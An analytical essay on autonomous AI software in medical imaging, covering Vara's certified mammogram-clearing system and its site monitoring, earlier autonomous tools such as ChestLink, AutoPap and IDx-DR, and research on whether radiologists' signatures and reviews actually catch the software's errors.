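Vara moved in stages toward software that clears mammograms on its own. Vara's *Challenging the status quo* describes an earlier version of the product that filled in the report for normal mammograms in advance, but a radiologist still read them. Vara's researchers proposed this approach in 2022 and said its advantage was reducing work "without discarding the final oversight of the radiologists", as Ridley reports. In October 2025 the company received a European certificate for software that acts as an independent second reader (Vara (2025)). On 2 September 2026 it announced a class IIb certificate under the Medical Device Regulation for what it calls autonomous triage.

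The new certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms or the further tests that follow a recall, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist reads every screening examination that the software does not clear (Vara (2026)). This is a lower standard than European programmes apply now. A country that adopted the minimum would give up both human readings of the clearly normal mammograms and one of the two readings of the rest, including the suspicious ones.

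Vara credits the certificate more to its monitoring system, ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), than to the software that reads the images. ATMON sets the threshold for each screening site, then tracks the site's mammography machines, the condition of the computer system and daily performance signals. It also tracks recall and cancer detection rates, according to a post by Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff (Vara). If these measurements fall outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Setting thresholds site by site is sensible. A research system that also removes low-risk mammograms from the reading list performed differently on different scanner models, and its model card, *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography*, suggests considering separate thresholds for sites and scanners.

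How quickly such monitoring could detect a fault depends on which signal it tracks. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month, 12 of whom have cancer, and its radiologists find every cancer in the images they read. A new scanner then raises the share of cancers that the software clears from 3.3% to 10%, as in the larger invented programme. The site now finds an average of 10.8 cancers a month instead of 11.6. The monthly number varies by three or four by chance, so the site would need about six years of results to be reasonably sure that anything had changed.

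The same fault would be obvious if it affected every site at once. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. Across that many women, detection would drop from about 1,450 cancers a month to 1,350, which is more than chance would explain. Detection rates can expose a bad software update across a country, but not a problem with one site's scanner. For a single site, ATMON has to rely on faster signals, such as a sudden rise in the share of mammograms that the software classifies as normal. A fault that lets more cancers through without changing that share could last for years.

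Muff compares the arrangement to an autopilot, which flies the stable stretches of a journey and hands control back to the pilots for take-off, landing and emergencies. The comparison is slightly too favourable, because pilots watch the instruments while the autopilot flies, whereas a radiologist whom ATMON calls back has seen none of the images that the software cleared. Returning to full reading protects women screened afterwards, but any wrong results from the previous weeks have already been sent out. In its announcement and Muff's post, Vara does not say whether radiologists would go back and read the mammograms cleared in those weeks.

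The company also claims that ATMON provides the continuous human oversight that the EU AI Act will require. On the reading of Article 14 given earlier, supervising the whole system can be enough, so the claim could hold even without a reader. But ATMON is itself software, so human oversight would still require a screening programme to have named staff who receive ATMON's warnings, understand them and can switch off clearing on their own judgement. The Next Web calls Vara "early rather than compliant" because the duty does not yet apply to medical devices.

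Vara has not named the notified body that assessed the product, The Next Web reports. Its two September documents do not give the share of mammograms that the software would clear, the share of cancers among them, or the limits at which ATMON intervenes. Vara presents the PRAIM study as important evidence, but PRAIM tested software that supported radiologists who read every image, and Vara paid for the study, according to MedTech Dive. The certificate shows that a notified body accepted the evidence for clearing, but a screening programme would need to see that evidence to compare clearing by software with its own readers.

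National rules decide whether a programme may use the product. Vara, which is based in Germany, says that more than half of the country's screening programme runs on its software (more than 60%, according to Muff's post). Yet the German screening directive requires two doctors to read every mammogram without knowing each other's opinion, and the draft that G-BA published in July 2026 kept this requirement. In November 2025, the committee's impartial members wrote that they expected the federal environment ministry, which is responsible for radiation protection, to consider AI in double reading, with a scientific assessment to follow if a preliminary review was favourable (G-BA (2025)). Muff does not expect programmes to adopt autonomous triage "tomorrow", but he argues that the certificate gives screening guideline writers an actual product to consider.

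### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

Radiology had software that worked without a reader before Vara's product. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received its European CE mark in March 2022, AuntMinnie reports. It identifies chest X-rays that are very likely to be normal, writes their reports and takes them off the radiologist's reading list, leaving all the others for a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* adds that an analytics page gives users real-time updates and daily summaries of the cases ChestLink handles alone. A hospital can therefore see each day how many X-rays the software has cleared, but it cannot tell how many of them were abnormal without reading some of them.

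A chest X-ray can show so many conditions that Oxipit designed the software to clear only X-rays any radiologist would call normal. This makes the task safer, but it leaves many normal X-rays for people to read.

The Swedish imaging company Sectra agreed to buy Oxipit in March 2026 and has since completed the purchase, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. Sectra offers ChestLink to hospitals in Europe through its online marketplace and plans to seek approval elsewhere. Sectra (2026) says that hospitals in several countries use Oxipit's products, which also include software for CT and bone imaging, but it names no hospital where ChestLink clears X-rays. Researchers tested the software on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at hospitals in the Copenhagen region, but not in routine use. Four years after certification, there is much clearer public evidence that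 hospitals can buy ChestLink than that they let it report on its own.

### Older systems that worked without a reader

Vara claims to be first only for breast screening, and outside radiology the practice goes back to the 1990s.

| System | In use or authorised from | What it decided without a human reader | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPap, for cervical smears | 1998 (US) | Up to 25% of slides needed no further review | People read all other slides, and the system chose at least 15% for a second human look |
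| Automated grading in Scotland, for diabetic eye disease | About 2011 | Good-quality photographs showed no disease | People graded all other photographs |
| IDx-DR, for diabetic eye disease | 2018 (US) | Whether to refer the patient or repeat the test in a year | Patients without usable photographs went to an eye specialist |
| ChestLink, for chest X-rays | 2022 (EU) | High-confidence normal X-rays | Radiologists read all other X-rays |

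AutoPap scanned slides of cervical cells and ranked them by how likely they were to be abnormal. The laboratory could file the lowest-ranked slides without anyone examining them. Its successor, FocalPoint, also guided readers to suspicious areas on the remaining slides. In *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology*, Kitchener and colleagues (2011) tested FocalPoint and a rival guidance system in England on samples from more than 73,000 women. Readers guided by the systems found 8% fewer of the serious precancerous changes than readers working without them, and the researchers advised against assisted reading. But they judged that filing the lowest-ranked slides unexamined was very reliable for routine samples, where it would have missed fewer than 1% of such changes.

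That contrast supports Rajpurkar and Topol, because dividing the slides worked better than reading them jointly. It does not show that filing would be as safe with another kind of image. England never had to settle the question for smears, because its programme later switched to testing first for the virus that causes most cervical cancer, which left far fewer slides to read.

In Scotland, people with diabetes have regular photographs taken of the retina, at the back of the eye. Software checks whether the photographs are clear enough and looks for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of damage. In *The efficacy of automated "disease/no disease" grading*, Philip and colleagues (2007) tested this method on 6,722 patients. The software detected 90.5% of those with any retinal disease, against 86.5% for manual grading, but its specificity was 67.4%, against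 95.3%. It would therefore have cleared about two-thirds of the healthy patients without a human grader and sent the rest to one. The programme accepted many false alarms at this first stage because they took up only a grader's time and did not require the patient to return.

IDx-DR took on more. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it for use in primary care, where staff photograph the eyes of a patient with diabetes and the software either advises a visit to an eye specialist or a repeat test in 12 months. No clinician interprets the photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten American primary care sites. Staff with little training took the photographs. An expert reading centre judged the participants' eyes separately, using wider photographs and a scan of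 the retina's layers. Full results were available for 819 people:

| | More than mild disease | No more than mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software advised a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Software advised a repeat test in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

The software found 87% of the people with disease and correctly cleared 90% of the others, above the goals of 85% and 82.5% the researchers had set in advance. A clear result was still wrong for 25 of 581 people, or about 1 in 23. Nobody would accept that rate in breast screening. It is easier to defend in screening for diabetic eye disease because the disease usually develops slowly and patients return after a year. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly eye examination, so the software often provides a check they would not otherwise have had. When software clears a woman's mammogram in Europe, she loses two readings she would otherwise have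 had, and in Germany her next invitation comes after about two years.

The Next Web calls IDx-DR the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. That is right if "diagnostic" means giving patients both positive and negative results, since AutoPap and the Scottish software settled only the normal cases. Vara's product also settles only normal cases. It differs from those two in the disease it covers, in removing two existing readings for each image it clears, and in automatically returning individual sites to human reading.

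### The terms on which software may decide

People who want to divide control by case usually accept several conditions. One is that the software's task must be narrow. Vara's certificate excludes women with symptoms, AutoPap could file no more than a quarter of the slides on its own, and IDx-DR's trial excluded people already diagnosed with retinal disease. These limits matter because a threshold chosen on healthy women at routine screening may not be reliable for a woman who comes in with a lump.

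The second condition is a stop rule, which is hard to combine with the argument from scarcity. Suppose a site with 2,000 women a month clears 60% of the mammograms and has two radiologists read the rest. That takes 1,600 readings a month, which would immediately rise to 4,000 if ATMON returned the site to full reading. At the Norwegian median of 25 seconds, the increase is about 17 hours of reading a month, which a neighbouring site could probably cover. If a faulty update stopped clearing everywhere Vara's software runs in Germany, the extra work would be more than 2,000 hours a month. It would also have to be done by qualified readers. German rules generally require each doctor to read the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year, and a doctor who reads 10,000 now would fall to 4,000 if software cleared 60% of them. A country that introduces clearing therefore has to keep more trained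 readers than its daily work requires, which uses up part of the saving.

Software also has to be monitored for as long as it is in use, and Germany already monitors its doctors in a similar way. Under the directive in G-BA's draft, readers judge a set of test mammograms about once a year and receive counts of their false alarms and missed findings every six months. A doctor who shows serious failings on the test set has to repeat it, and loses the authorisation to read if they recur. A programme could test software on the same set after every update. Cleared images would also need the sampling and follow-up described earlier, because the six-monthly figures come from later stages of screening, which a cleared mammogram never reaches.

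Finally, somebody has to be responsible for the errors. Some developers have offered to accept liability, but a patient also needs a person within the health service who is responsible for the result. Under the German directive, the doctor in charge of a screening unit is already responsible for each woman's result, although two other doctors may have read her mammogram. A law that allowed clearing could make the same doctor responsible for cleared mammograms. That doctor could reasonably accept this responsibility only with the ability to see the software's error rates, adjust its threshold for sending images to readers and turn it off without asking the manufacturer.

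## The case that a clinician's signature does not settle the question

A doctor who is responsible for what software does needs some control over it. Critics of human-oversight rules apply this standard to every clinician who signs a report. They argue that a clinician's signature does not prove that the software only assisted her, because she may have had no real chance to reach a different result. In that case, the software replaced her judgement even though she signed the report.

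Suppose a radiologist opens a list of 200 screening mammograms that software has labelled normal and confirms them all in an hour, spending 18 seconds on each. The median reading time in Norway is 25 seconds, so her pace alone does not show whether she read the images quickly or clicked through them. The hospital's records would contain the same 200 signatures in both cases.

### How oversight can excuse weak software

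*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they often cannot. Second, they make faulty algorithms look acceptable. When critics object that a tool makes mistakes, an agency can reply that a person will make the final decision. The agency then adopts the tool without showing that the person can catch its mistakes, and if the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person.

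The same thing could happen in a screening programme. Suppose software labels 10 of a programme's 60 cancers as normal. No programme should let it clear mammograms on its own, but a hospital might still buy it because a radiologist confirms each label. If she reads carefully and finds half of those cancers, 5 go undetected. If she confirms the labels out of habit, all 10 go undetected, and those patients are no better off than if the software had cleared their mammograms alone.

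This can happen even when overseers are careful. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. He would shift the burden from the individual to the institution, which would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its human oversight plan works. For a hospital, that would mean testing whether its own readers catch the software's errors at the planned pace before relying on them to do so.

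### Elish's moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame even though she had little control over the failure. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the plane switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. A pilot then raised the nose when he should have lowered it. News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on that model. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes and that automation has made flying much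 safer. She objects that designers and software had taken over much of the control while formal responsibility stayed with the pilot.

A radiologist who signs 200 normal labels is in a comparable position if the hospital chose the software, the threshold and the pace. The comparison is limited because Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. She contrasts these with the massive overdoses that the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients in the 1980s. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

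A missed cancer also comes to light slowly, but the hospital still has the mammogram, so another doctor can point to the tumour and see who signed the report. Radiologists seem aware of this. Two-thirds of those in a Philips survey named liability as a top worry, according to Hughes's *In the Loop, On the Loop, Off the Loop* (2026). Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, so her argument does not predict what jurors or courts would decide. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which does address the law, finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and urges British and European lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating" the person.

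### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Whether a signature is enough depends on what the signer is there to do. In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize lawmakers for seldom specifying this. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, assuming that the strengths of both will combine. They overlook the new problems this creates, such as people having to stay alert for rare errors.

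Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a person might fill. The table applies them to the radiologist with the 200 mammograms.

| Role | What the radiologist would do | Is a signature alone enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch wrong labels, including errors that mainly affect one group of women | No |
| Resilience | Take over when the software fails | No |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the result | No, though it may look as if she has reasons |
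| Dignitary | Make sure that a person has considered each woman | No |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Formally, but perhaps unfairly |
| Stand-in | Show that the hospital has done something about the risks of automation | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Yes, slightly |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a person | Yes |
| Interface | Connect the software with patients and other doctors | Only for passing on the result |

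A signature alone therefore works best for the roles that do least to improve accuracy. It can also seem to satisfy a demand for accountability. Crootof and colleagues consider it legitimate to hold a person responsible if she has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. The radiologist has the training to judge a mammogram and the formal power to reject a label. But if she can confirm the label with one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation and puts her behind schedule, she has less power to reject it than her formal authority suggests.

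### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to define more precisely when people control an automated system. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) began with weapons and extended their account to other technologies, such as self-driving cars. They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. From this theory they derived two conditions, and a system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

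The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. Testing this means asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow. It classified new pictures correctly as long as the wolves had snow behind them, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, software that relied on a quirk of a scanner instead of signs of cancer could do well until the hospital replaced the scanner.

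For one of the 200 mammograms, the test is what would have happened if the woman had had a small tumour. The software might have scored the image as suspicious and kept it off the list. If it had labelled the image normal anyway, the radiologist might have seen the tumour. But if the radiologist confirms every label, only the software responds to the tumour. She then does nothing to help detect cancer, although the arrangement may still detect it fairly well.

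The arrangement also has to respond to people's values. If the people running a screening programme decided that missing a cancer was twice as bad as they had assumed, somebody would have to change the software's threshold, which a radiologist cannot do by reading the images on her list, however carefully.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold that person to account for its effects. It is not enough for one person to understand the technology and another to accept responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon.

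The equivalent failure in screening would occur if a manufacturer knew that its software missed faint cancers but relied on radiologists to find them, while the radiologist knew that she was answerable for her reports but believed that the list contained almost no cancers. If nobody else understood both the software's weakness and their own responsibility for the results, the arrangement would fail the tracing condition, even though the radiologist had signed all 200 reports.

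To prevent this, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give users a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and give designers a duty to make that check possible. The radiologist should therefore find out how often the labels are wrong and how long she will have for each image. She can do this only if the manufacturer and the hospital have measured the error rate and share it with her.

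The two conditions do not favour keeping a reader for every image. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the idea that a person must always decide close to the moment of action. A screening director who knows how many cancers the software misses, chooses the threshold and accepts responsibility could meet the tracing condition for mammograms that nobody reads. People could then have more control over the images the software clears alone than over the 200 hurried confirmations.

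Meeting the conditions would not make the director's choice a good one, since someone who knowingly accepted many missed cancers to save money could meet them too. People can also disagree about whether a system meets the conditions, because the account does not specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them.

### Four questions to ask instead

These arguments suggest four questions that would mark the line between assistance and replacement better than a signature:

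- Does a person see the image before the result takes effect?
- Could that person have found otherwise with the time and information given?
- How often do they find otherwise?
- Which human reading existed before and is now gone?

Asking whether a person sees the image distinguishes clearing, where no one does, from the other designs. Asking whether the clinician could have reached a different finding tests whether she had the power, information, judgement and time to do so. How often she actually disagrees with the software gives some evidence of whether her presence affects the results, which the tracking condition leaves open. Comparison with earlier practice is needed because the critics focus on the person who remains. When software replaces the second reader, the first may work as carefully as before, but half of the human readings are gone.

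The disagreement rate is the hardest of these to interpret. At the error rate in the original invented programme, a radiologist who confirmed 200 images an hour would see a cancer about once every 15 hours. If she agreed with every label for a day, she might be confirming them blindly, or there might have been nothing to find. Frequent disagreement is no better evidence, because she may be recalling healthy women. Green also warns that override rates prove little by themselves.

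A hospital could learn more by also having its radiologists read old mammograms that the software had labelled normal, from women known to have had cancer. If they find 20 of 40 such cancers without seeing the label but only 8 when they see it, the label has led them to miss 12 cancers, and their signatures on normal results are weaker evidence than the hospital assumed. Researchers make the same kind of comparison in experiments on readers' errors.

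Large time savings are another reason to look closely. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which findings are real. If radiologists become much faster after a hospital introduces such software, the hospital should find out which part of the work they have stopped doing.

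### iKang's smaller staff

The Chinese company iKang sells health check-ups, mostly to employers, at more than 150 branches. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes how the company reorganised the reading of its X-rays and CT scans. iKang began testing AI in 2021 and introduced it at every branch in 2025. The software now reads each image first and marks suspicious areas. A radiologist, usually at one of 16 regional centres, then checks the marks, looks over the rest of the image and makes the final judgement. The number of radiologists fell from about 400 to 160, while the company continued to read up to 8 million images a year.

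A person therefore sees every image before the result takes effect, but may not have time to disagree. At 8 million images a year, the average radiologist's annual share rose from 20,000 to 50,000. A radiologist working 250 eight-hour days a year would have to read 25 images an hour, which allows about 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. This is much longer than 18 seconds and seems workable for a chest X-ray, though it is tight for a CT scan. iKang estimates that reading time per image fell by about half. That would explain a doubling of output per radiologist, but output rose two and a half times, so the remaining radiologists must also spend more of their day reading.

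Gong and colleagues do not report how often radiologists reject the software's marks or find something it missed. The company checks a sample of the radiologists' readings, penalises errors and pays bonuses for extra readings, so radiologists have incentives to be both careful and fast.

Before the change, the two radiologists at a typical branch divided the images between them, so one radiologist read each image, as now. By that measure, iKang has kept a human reading of every image while cutting 60% of its radiologists' posts. But radiologists no longer search each image unaided before seeing any marks. iKang generally kept its more experienced radiologists. It also needs a supply of new ones, and fewer junior radiologists would get the practice under this arrangement.

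Gong and colleagues report that missed findings and misreadings became rarer, and the company says customer complaints fell by about half from a small base. These improvements cannot be credited to the software alone, because iKang also chose better readers, moved them to regional centres and changed their pay.

### Reports that software drafts

Software that writes reports makes a signature even harder to interpret. Aidoc's First Read, an investigational product, analyses an image and drafts the whole report for a radiologist's final approval. Hall (2026), in *Aidoc’s First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*, notes that the company acknowledges the risk of errors and automation bias. A busy radiologist might check that the draft is plausible without searching the image for anything it leaves out.

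On 30 November 2026 Aidoc released preliminary results from its own study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Specialist radiologists reviewed the finished reports without knowing which had involved First Read. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports that they found discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports with the software and 4.4% without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

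Aidoc's figures are a reason to use the product if they hold up in ordinary practice, but they do not show whether it assists or replaces radiologists. Finished reports would improve if radiologists combined the drafts with their own careful reading, but they might also improve if the drafts were very good and radiologists signed them almost unread. To find out which is happening, a hospital would have to compare each draft with the signed report and test radiologists with drafts that contain known errors.

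Hughes describes another model, trained on 8 million pairs of X-rays and reports, whose drafts radiologists accepted without modification 70.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for reports by human radiologists. The reviewers changed or rejected more than a quarter of both kinds, so they were evidently not approving everything. However, the acceptance rates do not distinguish corrected diagnoses from changes in wording, and reviewers in a test may be more careful than doctors at the end of a shift.

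Other drafting tools are already on sale. HOPPR's Presto takes findings from AI models that a radiology practice has selected and places them in each radiologist's own report template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). The finished report may look much the same whether the radiologist wrote it or only approved it. A hospital would have to keep the drafts to know how much its doctors contribute.

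Whether a drafting tool removes a human reading depends on who wrote the reports before. If a radiologist used to read each image alone and dictate the report, she still reads the image but starts from the software's draft. If software instead took over the preliminary reports that residents write at the Geneva hospital, one doctor would read each scan instead of two, although the same senior radiologist would sign the final report.

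### What a signature is still good for

Defenders of the signature can reply that an imperfect check may be much better than none. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have been different to begin with, but even a poor check probably spared many people a false accusation. Green describes child-welfare staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

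Michigan's reviewers had an easier task than the radiologist with her list, because most of the accusations they might see were false, whereas she is looking for about one cancer in 3,000 images. In the larger invented programme, before the scanner fault, reading every cleared mammogram took 42 hours for each cancer found. At 18 seconds an image, it would take 30 hours. If the "normal" label also halved the radiologists' success, they would still help 5 women, but it would take 60 hours for each. A programme with enough readers might think that worthwhile, but one with a long queue of women waiting for further tests might find more cancers by spending those hours on the queue.

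A signature also assigns a duty before anything goes wrong. The radiologist knows that she has to look at the image, and the patient knows whom to ask about the result. The duty gives the radiologist grounds to object if the hospital sets a pace too fast for her to read properly. This answers part of Elish's worry, because someone who must sign can refuse to, which nobody is in a position to do when many people share a vague responsibility.

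But her refusal protects patients only if the hospital accepts it without punishing her or passing the list to a faster colleague. The hospital therefore has a duty to give her enough time and tell her how often the software is wrong. If it cannot give her time to disagree, it should stop presenting her signature as a safeguard and judge the arrangement by the standards it would apply to clearing.

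## Can readers catch the software's errors?

A hospital that treats a radiologist's signature as a safeguard assumes that she will notice when the software is wrong. The view that a clinician must answer for every image depends on this assumption, while critics of the signature expect it to fail often. Researchers can test the assumption by showing readers incorrect software results and counting how many they correct. This test doesn't show whether software helps readers overall, because a reader can find more cancers with software than without it, yet miss more of the cancers that the software missed than she would have missed alone.

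### Experiments with wrong results

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

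| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the software's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

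These figures are not rates of missed cancer, since a radiologist can choose the wrong category and still make the right decision about recall. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that the ratings had no consequences for patients and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than software makes in clinical use. The high error rate could have made the effect look smaller or larger than it would be in practice. Frequent errors gave the radiologists more chances to notice that something was wrong, whereas software that rarely errs might make them less watchful.

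*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with the software's marks and once without. On scans where the software had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but in only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The groups were small, but the result suggests that experts can dismiss false marks.

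A cancer that the software missed is harder to catch because there is no mark to inspect. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers from the NHS screening programme judged 60 examinations with and without software. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the software. The experiment was small and used a set with unusually many software errors, but it is close to the test that a hospital would need to run on its own readers. The result counts against relying on readers as a safeguard.

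Assistance may still be worthwhile at those rates. Suppose a programme has 60 cancers and the software flags 50 of them. A reader working alone would find 48. With the software, she accepts 48 of the 50 flagged cancers and looks for the other 10 herself.

| Who decides | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Reader alone | 48 |
| Software alone | 50 |
| Reader with software, finding 39% of what it missed | About 52 |
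| Reader with software, finding 71% of what it missed | About 55 |

The reader finds more cancers with the software than without it, although she has become much worse at catching its errors. A study that reported only the totals would show a gain of four cancers but not the three she would have found if she had searched as well as before.

Warning doctors about such errors may not be enough. Sánchez reports a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Half of them received suggestions with serious errors in three cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without preventing it. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice misled doctors about as much whether they thought it came from AI or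 a human expert. That is a reason to hide the first reader's opinion from the second in double reading, whether the first reader is a person or software.

### Good advice that did not help

In some of these experiments, researchers planted the wrong suggestions, so those experiments show what can happen but not how often it does. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues instead gave 227 radiologists the real output of a chest X-ray algorithm. The radiologists judged past X-rays in four setups: the image alone, with the algorithm's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

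Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen image with a condition gets a higher score than one without it. This measure, called the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect reader. The algorithm reached 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. But radiologists who saw its estimates were no more accurate on average than those who did not.

The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the algorithm's, so they had not ignored it. Their accuracy improved when the algorithm predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but fell when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. The radiologists also took 4% longer with the algorithm. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%, which supports the earlier argument that readers benefit from information outside the image.

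Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and the study's participants performed about as well as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. But the participants saw only probabilities, with no marks on the image, and had little time to learn the algorithm's tendencies. Radiologists who use one product for years might learn when to rely on its output.

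Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists from the same experiment, this time across 15 chest conditions. On an error scale from 0 to 100, the algorithm's effect on individual radiologists ranged from increasing their error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. These changes are noticeable given that the radiologists' unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit.

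Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' unaided skill did not reliably predict how much the software helped them. A radiologist who happens to do badly on one set of readings will usually do better on the next, with or without software, so researchers who measure skill and improvement on the same cases will tend to conclude that software helps weak readers most. When Yu and colleagues used different cases for the two measurements, this pattern disappeared. The size of the algorithm's errors was a better predictor, and larger errors made radiologists' results worse.

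This seems to conflict with the finding by Dratsch and colleagues that experience gave some protection when the software's suggestion was wrong. But Yu and colleagues averaged over all cases, and in most of those an expert and a novice may both do well. A hospital therefore has some reason to keep inexperienced readers away from software that often errs, but it cannot tell from a radiologist's CV whether a good product will help her.

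### Four different mistakes

Several mistakes can lead a reader to a wrong result with software, and a remedy for one may make another worse.

Anchoring occurs when the label a reader sees first becomes the starting point for her own judgement. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI result. When they changed the rating, some said the software had helped them see something they had overlooked, while others trusted it more than their first impression. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the software, which suggests that software can make a reader surer of a rating without giving her any new reason for it.

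Readers also misjudge how much weight to give the software. Agarwal and colleagues describe this with a formula for how a radiologist changes her mind:

log(new odds) = *b* × log(strength of the software's evidence) + *d* × log(her own odds)

The odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the software's result is among patients with the condition than among those without it. For a perfect reasoner, *b* and *d* would both equal 1. In the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so on average they gave the software far too little weight compared with their own opinion.

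Underweighting alone would waste good advice, but it would not make decisions worse than unaided ones. The harm came from a third mistake, counting the same information twice. The radiologist and the algorithm work from the same image, so the same shadow often influences both, but the radiologists treated the algorithm's output as independent of their own judgment.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The software then gives a result that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the result is based on something she has not seen, her estimate should rise to 50% (odds of 1 to 1). If it is based only on the shadow she already took into account, her estimate should stay at 20%. With the weights from the experiment, she would arrive at about 30% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the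 second. Telling her to trust the software more would correct the first error but worsen the second.

The fourth mistake is to stop looking hard when abnormal images are rare. In the original invented screening programme, the software's low-risk group contained one cancer for every 3,000 women. Suppose a faint shadow is 50 times as common in women with cancer as in others. In an ordinary screening list, where 0.6% of women have cancer, a woman with this shadow has a 23% chance of having it. If the shadow is equally informative in the low-risk group, the chance there is under 2%. A radiologist who sees the shadow in that group might reasonably decide not to recall the woman, but one who has not found a cancer in several days might miss it through inattention.

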